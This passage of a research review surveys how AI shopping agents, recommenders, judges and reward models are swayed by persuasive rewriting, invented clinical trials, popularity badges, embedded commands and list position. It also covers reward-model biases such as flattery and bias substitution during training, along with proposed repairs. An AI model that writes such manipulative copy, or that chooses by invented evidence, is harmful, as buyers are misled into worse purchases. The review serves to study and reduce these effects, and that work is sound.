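Most of the Harrow's new description supplies missing facts. Suppose a buyer asks for a kettle for green tea, which needs water well below boiling. From the old description, a model could pick the Harrow only by luck, but the new one gives the temperature range that shows the kettle fits. The seller gains because the choice is more accurate. This holds even if rivals do the same, because a model given every kettle's temperature range can choose even better for the buyer. Sellers can still mislead by including only flattering facts, which is one reason for the description to mention the beep.

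Restyling changes how a page reads but keeps its facts. Clearer writing helps readers and may help a model find a fact it would otherwise miss. Any other effect on the model's choice is a bias as defined earlier, and it makes the model less accurate whenever the model picks a worse product because its description is more polished. Restyled pages may also take longer to read. When Sourirajan and colleagues tested AutoGEO, its rewrites were on average 2.2 times as long as the originals.

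Inventing evidence harms the reader directly. Chu and Hou distinguish real authority claims, such as an actual certification, from vague ones like "clinically proven" and from made-up studies. Their experiments used made-up studies, such as the clinical trial described earlier, to find the upper limit of the effect. A buyer who trusts a product because of such a study pays for a result nobody measured, and the model may repeat the false claim as its reason for choosing the product.

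An author can also add false evidence by accident, because a language model told to add quotations to a page, but given no one to quote, may make them up. Sourirajan and colleagues scored how faithful the engine's answers remained to the original page. The score fell from 8.3 to 5.1 when the rewriter added quotations, and to 4.9 with their own system, which chooses a combination of edits for each page. It fell only to 8.0 when the rewriter shortened the text. These drops overstate the harm, because a true fact that wasn't on the original page lowers the score as much as a false one does. Authors still have good reason to check every added number and name.

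Rewriting can be more faithful when the instructions require it. Three volunteers compared 100 rewrites, produced with one set of E-GEO's optimized instructions, to the original listings. They rated the rewrites' faithfulness at 91 out of 100 on average, and none scored below 77.

E-GEO also told the rewriter to use extreme superlatives and guarantees. All five ranking models flagged every such listing as questionable, and GPT-5 ranked them about four places lower. E-GEO then optimized these instructions to raise the rank without triggering flags. The resulting prose was neutral. It gained half a place with GPT-5, and the models flagged it less than 8% of the time. In this case the optimizer moved towards factual writing, but a model that reads only the listing can't tell a calmly stated false figure from a true one.

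Huang, Cheng and Zeng (2026), in *Responsible Generative Engine Optimization*, propose limiting manipulative tone during the rewriting itself. They start from the persuasion knowledge model, a marketing theory of how people recognize and respond to persuasion. Their method looks for small changes to a text that raise its rank while making it seem less manipulative. It uses Langevin dynamics, a search that moves step by step towards a better combined score, with some randomness so that it doesn't get stuck. The search begins with evidence-based text and includes safeguards meant to keep the facts consistent.

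Readers would benefit from less hype, but the limit on tone covers only how manipulative a text seems. Text that sways a model's ranking without making readers suspicious could be harder to resist than an obvious advertisement. The proposal therefore depends more on its safeguards for the facts than on that limit.

### Small gains that shrink with company

In most of these tests, one author edits a page while the others leave theirs unchanged. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the edits work in other settings and what happens when several authors use them. It has more than 1,900 queries in six areas: shop products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. It measures how many places earlier the model cites or recommends a text after an edit.

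With GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of edit and area produced a statistically significant improvement. The best was adding a summary to the top of a shop listing, which moved the product up 0.36 places on average. Of the products with the summary, 61% kept their rank, 26% rose and 13% fell. Adding statistics, one of the best edits in 2023, moved debate pages down 0.8 places. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no edit produced a significant improvement in any area.

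Moving a shop product to the top of the model's input list raised it by 2.77 places in the model's ranking, nearly eight times the gain from the best edit. Conventional search optimization, which aims to get a page retrieved and listed early, therefore still matters.

Persuasive copy may do little to get a product through the search step. In a small test by Chu and Hou, a search system passed on only the five of ten products whose descriptions were most similar to the request. Adding the clinical claim barely affected whether a product got through. When no rival had the claim, the famous brand never got through, so the models never recommended it.

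Puerto and colleagues attribute the contrast with the 2023 results to the different measure, since a page can fill more of an answer without appearing earlier in it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Aggarwal and colleagues also had a score based only on citation position, and adding quotations raised it by about as much. The change of models and the wider range of tasks probably matter too.

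In C-SEO Bench, the average gain per adopter shrank steadily as more of the ten competitors made the same edit. This is partly arithmetic, since one product can move up only if another moves down, so the average gain must be about zero when all ten make the edit. The same applies to shares that add up to 100%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* concludes that tests with a single edited page can't predict the outcome once an edit is common. It recommends editing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pages, and measuring the effect on unedited pages as well.

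Even if the average gain is zero, some authors gain and others lose. When Aggarwal and colleagues had all five pages cite sources, the page that Google ranked fifth became 115% more visible and the top page became 30% less visible. They see this as a chance for small sites to compete with large ones. But the percentages make the overall effect look better than it is. The changes average about +25% across the five ranks even though total visibility can't rise, presumably because the largest percentage gains went to pages that started with small shares.

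Sourirajan and colleagues varied how many of a page's four rivals were optimized, from none to all, using a mix of methods. With gpt-oss-120b, an unedited page's share averaged 18.0% across these five levels of adoption, down from 20.0%. When all four rivals were optimized, a page with any one of the simple edits the researchers tracked was less visible than an unedited page is when no pages are optimized. The researchers' own system, which takes the competing pages into account, lost only 11% of its visibility as adoption rose, but it was competing against weaker methods. If all five authors used it, their shares would average 20% again.

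### Nine rivals and one famous brand

Chu and Hou's third experiment varied how many brands competed this way. Each model again chose among one famous skincare brand and nine invented ones with the same specifications. The famous brand always had a neutral description, while zero, one, three, six or all nine of its rivals had the moderate authority copy, which cited an invented clinical trial.

| Rivals with the claim | Famous brand's share, Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | All three | Share per rival with the claim |
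|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| 1 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 14.3% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 71.9% | 21.9% | 71.9% | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 89.4% | 46.9% | 91.2% | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 84.9% | 93.8% | 0.7% |

*Share of recommendations, from Chu and Hou. The last column is calculated from the combined share.*

The famous brand's share fell from 100% to 19.8% when one rival had the claim, but recovered to 93.8% when all nine did. Chu and Hou suggest that a claim stops distinguishing products once many of them make it, so the models default to the familiar brand.

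That is a strange way to use evidence. With nine optimizers, the famous brand is the only product in the list without a clinical trial, so a model that treats the claims as true should pick another product. If it instead discounts nine nearly identical claims, it should also discount a single claim that it can't check. The models seem to respond largely to whether a description stands out.

Chu and Hou define the gain from the claim when k rivals use it as a difference in probability:

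gain(k) = P(recommended with the claim) − P(recommended without it)

In 1,414 trials where some rivals had the claim and others didn't, the models never recommended a rival without it. The second term is therefore zero, and the gain is the share the famous brand loses, divided by k. The gain falls from +0.802 with one optimizer to +0.150 with three, +0.041 with six and +0.007 with nine.

Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by making a certain move whatever the others do, but if everyone makes it, all end up worse off than if nobody had. The first part of the comparison fits. If no other rival has the claim, adding it raises a brand's share of recommendations from 0% to 80.2%. If all eight others have it, adding it still raises the brand's share from 0% to 0.7%. Every rival therefore has a reason to add the claim, and those who add it first lose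 most of what they gained as the others follow. The nine rivals' combined share falls from 80.2% when one has the claim to 6.2% when all nine do.

The second part doesn't quite fit. The rivals had no recommendations before anyone optimized, so those that stayed out lost nothing, and even with nine optimizers each is 0.7 points better off than at the start. Counting the cost of writing the copy doesn't create a dilemma either. If that cost is worth less than 0.7 points of share, all nine still come out slightly ahead, and if it is worth more, the last rival has no reason to join.

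Sellers face a true dilemma only if they start with a share of recommendations to lose. Suppose ten equally famous brands each get 10% of recommendations, and a new claim would win most of them for a brand that used it alone. Each brand has a reason to add the claim, and a brand that refuses risks losing its 10%. Once all ten have added it, each is back at 10% and has paid for the copy. The results of Sourirajan and colleagues look more like this case, because their unedited pages started with a share and lost part of it.

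The famous brand in the experiment also couldn't respond. A real company that lost four-fifths of its recommendations would add a clinical claim of its own, and probably has a real trial to cite. The experiment doesn't show which brand would get more recommendations if both made clinical claims.

### The platform's part

A shopping platform decides which products a model sees and in what order, so it can strengthen or weaken the effect of sellers' edits. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market with one platform, six sellers and a shopping agent. The agent is a formula rather than a real language model. It scores each product as:

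U = α × quality − β × price + bias

Products with higher scores are more likely to win. The bias term is larger for products with a high position, a badge, a decoy for comparison or persuasive wording, and wording has more effect in prominent positions. Affonso set these biases to match measurements of real models. The sellers learn by trial and error how heavily to optimize their descriptions and how much to bid for a good position. The platform learns how much weight to give bids when ranking products.

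The measure of success is consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price. It averaged 0.303 when the platform ranked by quality and no seller optimized. It rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned, and fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned, because the platform came to sell the best positions. When both learned, it fell by 37.1%, more than twice the 17.4% drop predicted by adding the separate effects.

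When products were ranked by quality, sellers' edits helped buyers. Better products had higher profit margins, so their sellers could spend more on descriptions, and these edits steered the agent towards better products. When products were ranked by bids, sellers of weak products could buy the top positions, where persuasive wording works best. The platform and the sellers don't need to coordinate for this to happen, since each profits separately from the agent's biases.

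In another test, Affonso fixed the weight of the bids and let only the sellers learn. Their edits helped buyers at every weight tested from 0 to 0.67, but reduced consumer surplus by 69% at a weight of 1, where bids alone decided the ranking. Affonso describes the shift from benefit to harm as abrupt, but tested no weights between 0.67 and 1, so the harm could also build up gradually in that range.

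The benefit to buyers depends on the assumption about profit margins. If cheap, poor products earned the most per sale, their sellers could afford the most optimization, and the same edits might harm buyers even on a platform that ranks by quality. Ranking by quality also requires information about which products are good, and much of that information comes from the sellers' descriptions.

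## How the effects differ between models and generations

Claims of popularity and authority shift most models' choices in the same direction, and they still influenced some models released in 2026. But one model can respond several times as strongly as another, and neither a newer version nor training in reasoning reliably weakens the effect. Preferences about length and list position are less stable, and some have reversed from one version of a model to the next.

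### Four models and the same weaker options

BiasRecBench, a set of tests by Tang and colleagues, allows direct comparison between models because they all face the same choices. Each case has five options, and the best product or job candidate beats each rival on a single requirement. In paper review, the best option is an accepted paper that reviewers rated above 7, and the rivals are borderline rejections rated between 5 and 6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not among the models tested, helped write the weaker options.

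The researchers measured accuracy, the share of cases in which a model picks the best option, before and after adding a cue to one of the weaker options. They used 200 cases per setting and averaged three runs.

| Cue on a weaker option | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper: prestige | −32.5 | −38 | −10 | −17 |
| Paper: popularity | −25.5 | −12 | −8 | −16 |
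| Paper: bold claims of novelty | 0 | −3 | −2 | +4 |
| Product: popularity | −24 | −28.5 | −19.5 | −18.5 |
| Product: invented top brand | −10 | −9 | −8.5 | −5.5 |
| Product: sales pressure | −2.5 | +0.5 | −18 | +0.5 |
| Candidate: endorsement | −20.5 | −42 | −8.5 | −5.5 |
| Candidate: elite background | −10.5 | +0.5 | −10 | +6.5 |
| Candidate: irrelevant note | −19.5 | −9 | −10.5 | −29 |

*Change in accuracy in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies in Tang and colleagues. For popular products and Gemini 3 Pro, they print a fall of 24.5 points, but their accuracies of 84.0% and 55.5% differ by 28.5.*

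Prestige claims on papers and popularity claims on products lowered the accuracy of all four models. A typical prestige note said that the paper came from Google DeepMind or that a Turing Award winner had supervised it. Such notes cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 95% to 57%, but GPT-4o's only from 94% to 84%. Not all of this drop is bias, since one note says three senior area chairs recommended the paper as a "must-accept", which would be good evidence of quality if it were true.

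By contrast, sales pressure from notes such as "Flash Sale: 90% OFF" lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 18 points but barely affected the other three models. Padding a weaker option with extra words had little effect on any model, changing accuracy by between −6.5 and +1 points across all settings.

Bold claims of novelty also had little effect, although Li and colleagues found that such claims raise a paper's review score by about 0.2 points. The two results are compatible, because a rise that small would rarely lift a borderline paper above one that reviewers clearly preferred.

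The smaller figures in the table are unreliable because accuracy without any cue varies between rows that should describe the same task. In recruitment, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without a cue is 91% in one row and 56.5% in another, and Tang and colleagues don't explain why. An irrelevant note lowers the model's accuracy by 9 points from the lower figure, but the drop would be 43.5 points from the higher one.

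The largest effects remain despite this problem. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 28 points below its lowest clean result for papers when the weaker paper had a prestige note. It was 16.5 points below the lowest clean result for shopping when the weaker product had a popularity claim, and 15 points below the lowest for recruitment when the weaker candidate had an endorsement.

The apparent benefit of urgency is more doubtful. Notes saying, for example, that a weaker candidate had a competing offer raised the accuracy of all four models by 4 to 8 points, as if the pressure counted against that candidate. Accuracy rose by about 19 points in three smaller models, but their clean accuracy was unusually low in that row, and the notes mostly brought it back to near the level of other rows.

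Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro, was not generally harder to sway. Endorsements of job candidates lowered its accuracy by twice as many points as the older model's, while popularity claims on papers lowered it by half as many. In shopping, a direct command to pick a weaker product lowered the older model's accuracy by 46 points but did not lower the newer one's.

### A wider gap in quality

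Tang and colleagues deliberately kept the differences between options small, because an obvious winner would leave little room for anything else to affect the model's choice. To check this, they tested GPT-4o on a second set of job candidates in which the best candidate met all three criteria and the others met only one.

| Cue on a weaker candidate | Rivals miss one criterion | Rivals miss two criteria |
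|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | 85% → 73.5% | 98.5% → 99% |
| Elite background | 85% → 78% | 98% → 98% |
| Irrelevant note | 85% → 71.5% | 98.5% → 98.5% |
| Padding | 85% → 78.5% | 99% → 98.5% |

*GPT-4o's accuracy before and after adding the cue, from Tang and colleagues.*

When the gap was wider, no cue lowered accuracy by more than half a point. Cherep and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulated shop, where added sentences mattered less when the products differed in price and rating.

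The cues may still have had some influence on the model. With the narrow gap, the endorsement raised GPT-4o's picks of the weaker candidate from 13% to 26.5%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4. The same multiplier would raise a candidate from 1% to only 2.4%, or about three extra picks in 200 cases. The test is too small to distinguish a weaker influence from an equally strong one that rarely changes the choice.

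The practical result for an author is the same either way. A claim can decide the choice between closely matched options, but it is unlikely to make a model choose one that clearly fails to meet the user's request. Closely matched options are common, because a search for a kettle or a phone case can return many products that all meet the request.

### Reasoning before choosing

A model that works through a problem before answering might notice that a cue is irrelevant. Tang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-14B and a counterpart of the same size trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

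| Cue on a weaker option | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Command, shopping | 89.5% → 8.5% | 91% → 45% |
| Command, papers | 77% → 38% | 81% → 49% |
| Prestige, papers | 78% → 51% | 77% → 56% |
| Popularity, shopping | 82.5% → 66.5% | 87.5% → 66.5% |
| Endorsement, recruitment | 71.3% → 68% | 81.3% → 68.7% |

*Accuracy before and after adding the cue, from Tang and colleagues.*

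The reasoning model resisted commands better than the ordinary model, at least in shopping, but still lost 46 points there. It had no consistent advantage against claims of popularity and authority. It lost less accuracy on papers with prestige notes, but more on popular products and endorsed candidates.

Reasoning may help less with such claims because they look like reasons. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to find a stainless steel deep frying pan. It first chose a pan with a three-layer base, citing its even heat. When a rival gained the labels "Amazon's Choice" and "Best Seller", the model switched and mentioned the labels in its explanation. (The example also shows how fine the margins are. The rival's title calls it a deep frying pan and the supposedly better product's title doesn't, so a shopper could reasonably have preferred the rival from the start.)

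Reasoning seems to be more effective at reducing the influence of list position. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort. Position affected the final choice mainly at lower effort. Some models were less likely to choose products in the middle of the list, and more effort reduced this penalty in all of these models. A product's position in a list is not a reason to choose it, so a model that has to justify its choice has little basis for relying on position.

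### When a shopping agent gets an upgrade

Newer shopping agents are better at spotting a clearly better deal, but not every release improves on the last. Allouah and colleagues showed agents eight products that were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick the cheaper one in 63.7% of trials, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 21.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.5%. When one product instead had a rating 0.1 stars higher, the failure rates were 57.3%, 6.7% and 28.7% respectively.

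Upgrading a model can change which product it chooses most often when the products differ in many ways. During one study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with the same products, and the model's most frequent choices of office lamp and toilet paper both changed. One fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share.

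The effect of placing a product in the top row of the page also reversed. Based on the published estimates, top-row placement lowered the product's odds of being chosen by about 7% with the preview and raised them by about 80% with the final version.

A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. Allouah and colleagues ran the same tests in early August and late September 2025. They found no significant change in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the top row more strongly in September.

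Agile Brand Guide's *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*, a marketing article, relays results for later models from the same research. One fitness watch's share of choices rose from about 45% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 77% with Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 25% with GPT-4.1 to 6% with GPT-5.1. The page position that GPT-4.1 favored most was the one GPT-5.1 favored least.

The response to badges was steadier. In a poster by Allouah and colleagues that includes these newer models, a "Sponsored" tag still lowers a product's chances of being chosen, and the shop's own endorsement still raises them. An endorsement may therefore keep helping a product even after an upgrade changes which products the model prefers.

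The effects of rewriting text carry over less well from one model to another. In one case, GPT-4.1 rewrote the title of a desk pad, adding the word "Large" and moving "non-slip" and "waterproof" nearer the front. The pad's market share rose by 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, by 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and by an unreliable 2.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 was given sales figures based on its own choices before it wrote the title, which may be why the title worked best on it. Anyone who tests a rewrite on one model could easily overestimate its effect on others.

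### Judges of 2024 and 2026

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) comes closest to testing the same cues on old and new models. The researchers gave the same tests to two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each judge compared two answers to a question, one known to be better. The researchers then changed something that shouldn't matter, for example by adding a made-up citation to the worse answer or rewriting an answer in an angry tone.

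A judge may also change its verdict by chance, so they sent each original prompt twice and calculated:

excess = CR − RR

CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge sees the same prompt again, and RR is the share that stay the same after the change. The excess is CR minus RR, so a judge that repeats 97% of its verdicts but keeps 85% once a citation is added has an excess of 12 points. Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if the 95% interval for the excess lies entirely above 5 points. BiasRecBench does not control for verdicts that would change on a repeat of the same prompt. One of the small models it tested changed 41% of its picks after a popularity claim while its accuracy fell by two points, and many of those changes may have been due to chance.

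The 2026 judges rarely changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places, and they tended to penalize padding. But made-up citations and emotional tone affected them as much as they affected the 2024 judges, if not more. The instructions may explain part of this contrast, because they tell the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers, and newer models may be better at following them. Both older judges also came from OpenAI, while the newer ones came from several developers, so it is hard to attribute the change to time alone.

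Old biases can reappear in new kinds of model. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which, like Jev, return a probability for each option instead of writing text. All eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Guessing would give 50%, so the tone must have counted against the better answer. Some readers would also dislike an angry answer, but hardly enough to prefer a less clear one most of the time.

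Evidence on length is mixed, as it was for reward models, where a preference for long answers had turned into a penalty in some tests. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Gemini and Llama judges preferred expanded answers, Claude preferred the shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the longer answer was the only complete one, all of them correctly chose it at least 88% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that length had almost no effect on any of 21 judges, much less than in studies from around 2023. The study used a single scoring method, and its authors warn against applying the result to other tasks.

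Newer versions of a model aren't always better judges. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive versions of several model families at rating how well a document answers a query. Llama models improved fairly steadily, Gemini Flash improved and then leveled off, and Qwen models improved in some versions and got worse in others.

### The same founders, a year later

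The longest comparison is Facchini's *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which had models from five providers decide whether to invest in a startup and how much. The pitch stayed the same within each comparison, while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, sending 248,400 requests in total.

Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 combinations of model and date. In October 2026, Facchini also tested six models on six different pitches and found a significant advantage in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all came from one model.

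The size of the advantage changed, however. Only one of the four models from the first round was still available under its old name a year later, and its premium for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. The other models' successors also favored these founders, but by different amounts. In one case, the advantage had shifted from how much the model invested to whether it invested at all.

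This premium is not purely a bias, because an elite degree is some evidence about a founder. The result also holds less consistently in hiring, where an invented elite background lowered the accuracy of only two of the four models in BiasRecBench. In that test, the candidate with the invented background lacked a qualification by design, while Facchini's founders were otherwise equal, so the university could more easily decide the choice between founders.

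For a year, models from several developers shared the same preference, which suggests a common source. Facchini mentions similar training data as a possible reason, but the experiment can't show whether the similarity lies in web text or preference data.

### What is known about current models

No published study seems to have tested the same phrase, such as "best seller" in a product description, on successive models up to those of late 2026. Such claims probably still have some effect, judging by the tests by Facchini and by Lukassen and colleagues, but those tests used founders and written answers rather than products. Models from mid-2026 still differed from one another. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) found in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* that misleading web pages changed the product and job rankings of Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro in most areas, but had much less effect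 on GPT-5.4 and Grok models.

| Effect | Direction across models and versions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity claim on a weaker product | Same in all four large models in BiasRecBench | 18.5 to 28.5 points of accuracy |
| Prestige claim on a weaker paper | Same in all four | 10 to 38 points of accuracy |
| Shop's own endorsement | Same in both generations tested by Allouah and colleagues | Varies between models |
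| Elite university | Same in all 16 of Facchini's runs | Changed from version to version |
| Sales pressure on a weaker product | Clear in GPT-4o only | 18 points in GPT-4o, at most 2.5 in the others |
| Length | Reversed between model families | Close to zero in some recent tests |
| Place in the list | Reversed between versions of Gemini and of GPT | Small in the 2026 judges, large in some shopping agents |
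| Favorite product | Often changed with an upgrade | Shifts of 20 to 30 points for some products |

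## What reduces the biases

Developers can correct some of a reward model's biases with little effort, but correcting one bias can strengthen another in the language model they train with that reward model. Nobody seems to have tested whether such corrections change which product or tool a model picks. There is more direct evidence for remedies applied when the model makes its choice. In the most detailed test, deleting praise from tool descriptions undid most of the harm the praise had caused.

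### Training on counterexamples

One way to reduce these biases is to add training pairs in which the rejected answer has a feature the reward model has learned to favor. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither answer had the target feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature, then paired it with the original chosen answer, which was still marked as the better one. They mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the data varied, then fine-tuned the reward models on the combined set.

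On average across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the version with the feature fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where the models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points. For length, it fell by only 3.4 points. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before the training, the models had preferred lists about as often as people did and flattery slightly less often, so training against these two features moved the models' preferences further from people's.

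In the new pairs, only the rejected response has the feature, so they teach a reward model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. Developers therefore need to know whether a model favors a feature too much or too little before they train against the bias. Flattery is harder to correct because the models preferred it at about the right rate but in the wrong cases. Pairs in which the flattering response always loses can't teach a model when people welcome flattery.

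Developers also need to know which features to look for. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for one reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, then filtered them with counterfactual tests. This left six suspected biases, all more specific than "length" or "confidence". The paper reports that training data built to target these biases made reward models more robust to them.

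### Removing a direction

Another repair leaves the reward model's training alone and changes the hidden state from which it calculates the reward. Fein and colleagues found a direction for each bias much as Gupta and colleagues did for each cue. For length, they subtracted the average hidden state for concise right solutions to school mathematics problems from the average for verbose ones, then scaled the difference to a length of 1. The result is the direction p. To score a new answer with hidden state h, they first changed it to:

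h′ = h − α (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how far h extends along p, and α sets how much of that to remove. If α is 1, nothing remains along p, so the reward can't depend on that direction.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, verbosity and correctness, and the reward is half the verbosity plus the correctness. A short right answer at (1, 4) gets 4.5, and a long wrong answer at (5, 3) gets 5.5. Here p is the verbosity direction, (1, 0). Removing it changes the hidden states to (0, 4) and (0, 3), so the right answer now gets the higher reward, 4 against 3.

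The method can correct a bias toward either long or short answers. On RewardBench 2, it cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 in the 2023 model, which had favored long answers. It raised the correlation slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, in Skywork-Llama-8B, which had given long solutions lower rewards in the mathematics test. Each reward model also picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems. Removing the length direction nearly eliminated the link between length and reward among solutions to the same problem, and average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

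The direction for doubt came from comparing answers that were identical except for a hedge. After this direction was removed, each reward model preferred unhedged answers on questions where it could identify the right answer, and hedged answers where it couldn't. The method also reduced position bias in three of the five models.

The earlier test with confidence labels showed that removing too much can destroy useful information. A higher correlation in this table means a reward model gives its top score to "high confidence" mainly on questions it can answer.

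| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

*Correlations from Fein and colleagues.*

Skywork-Qwen-8B did best with the whole direction removed. In the two Llama models, which were better calibrated to begin with, full removal did more harm than good, so a developer would have to tune α for each model.

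Removing the length, doubt and position directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues describe this as no meaningful loss, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points, about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

The method failed for flattery because it couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with their right ones or causing other losses. When a user suggests the right answer, agreeing also means being correct, so the reward model seems to represent agreement and correctness along overlapping directions. The researchers argue that the signal for the preference for particular models' styles is mixed up with content and varies with the prompt, so a single direction is unlikely to capture it.

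A reward model made of separate named parts may be easier to correct. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes one that scores answers against a rubric, with a weight for each behavior. The researchers fitted the weights to the preferences of a Gemma model guided by a constitution for Anthropic's Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive. Because each behavior has its own weight, the researchers could change this one directly. When they penalized sycophancy more, ratings of the same text depended much less on whether users said they liked or disliked it. The researchers also tried a version that never gives an undesirable behavior a positive weight.

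### Five styles at once

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to correct five style biases together while the reward model is in use. The five features are length, the number of paragraphs, the overlap in wording between question and answer, exclamation marks and bold type. Using 500 examples, the researchers found the neurons (individual values inside the model) whose activity was most strongly correlated with each feature. When the model scores two answers, x₁ and x₂, they fix these neurons at their median values, m*, and compare:

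r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

The aim is to compare the answers as if they were equally long, equally bold and so on. The method changes less than 2% of the neurons, mostly in the model's early layers.

Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that the new method avoids the trade-offs of simpler fixes, but it changed little. For FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 86.7% to 86.8%. Subtracting a penalty for length raised it to 89.7%. The penalty gained 7.2 points on pairs where the better answer was shorter and lost 1.7 points on pairs where it was longer, while the new method gained about 0.1 points on each.

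The effect was clearer after training. The researchers used a small reward model to label preference data and trained Llama 3 8B on that data. Without a repair, the trained model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's 47.5% of the time. Fixing the reward model's neurons raised this to 50.1%, and the length penalty lowered it to 40.2%. But when the comparison adjusted for length, the penalty did best. Its win rate was 44.5%, compared with 41.9% for fixing the neurons and 37.5% without a repair. The choice between the two repairs therefore depends partly on how much of the judge's preference for longer answers is legitimate. When a Gemma model replaced Llama, fixing the same reward model's neurons slightly lowered the unadjusted win rate.

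### Trading one bias for another

After developers remove one bias from a reward model, training can still exploit the others, a problem that gives the paper *Reward Bias Substitution* its name. Features such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated, so if a language model can no longer earn reward through one, training may push it further towards another.

Length and confidence are a good example, because hedges take up words. The researchers trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

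new reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

When λ is 8, removing a 12-token hedge gains 0.96 points. The original reward may also rise, since reward models tend to penalize doubt.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
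| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

*Results from Reward Bias Substitution. The third row gives the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would be guessing.*

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. The same training without the penalty did not affect confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. The researchers repeated each setting with four random seeds.

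The penalty's two side effects may have different causes, since a rise of 0.04 in stated confidence hardly explains a fall of 15 points in accuracy. The model may have needed the extra words to work out an answer, in which case the penalty was too strong. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, which suggests the model hadn't lost its knowledge.

Flattery may also be linked to length. The researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a dispute on Reddit and been judged in the wrong by other users. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Rewarding brevity could therefore encourage flattery, although the length penalty had no clear effect on flattery in the training experiment.

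### Why a test set can't certify a repair

Developers usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers. Training then produces a language model that writes different answers, and a bias that seemed to be gone may reappear in them. *Reward Bias Substitution* classifies repairs by their effects on the trained model:

| True quality of the answers | No other biased feature changes | Another biased feature changes |
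|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Harmless substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The researchers proved that no score calculated only from the fixed test answers can always distinguish success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every test answer.

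The proof uses four cases with the same test answers, reward model, repair and true quality scores, so every possible test score is also the same. The cases differ only in the reference model, from which training starts. Under the RLHF formula given earlier, the trained model depends on the reference model as well as the reward, so the same repair can lead to different results. Each case ends in a different one of the four outcomes.

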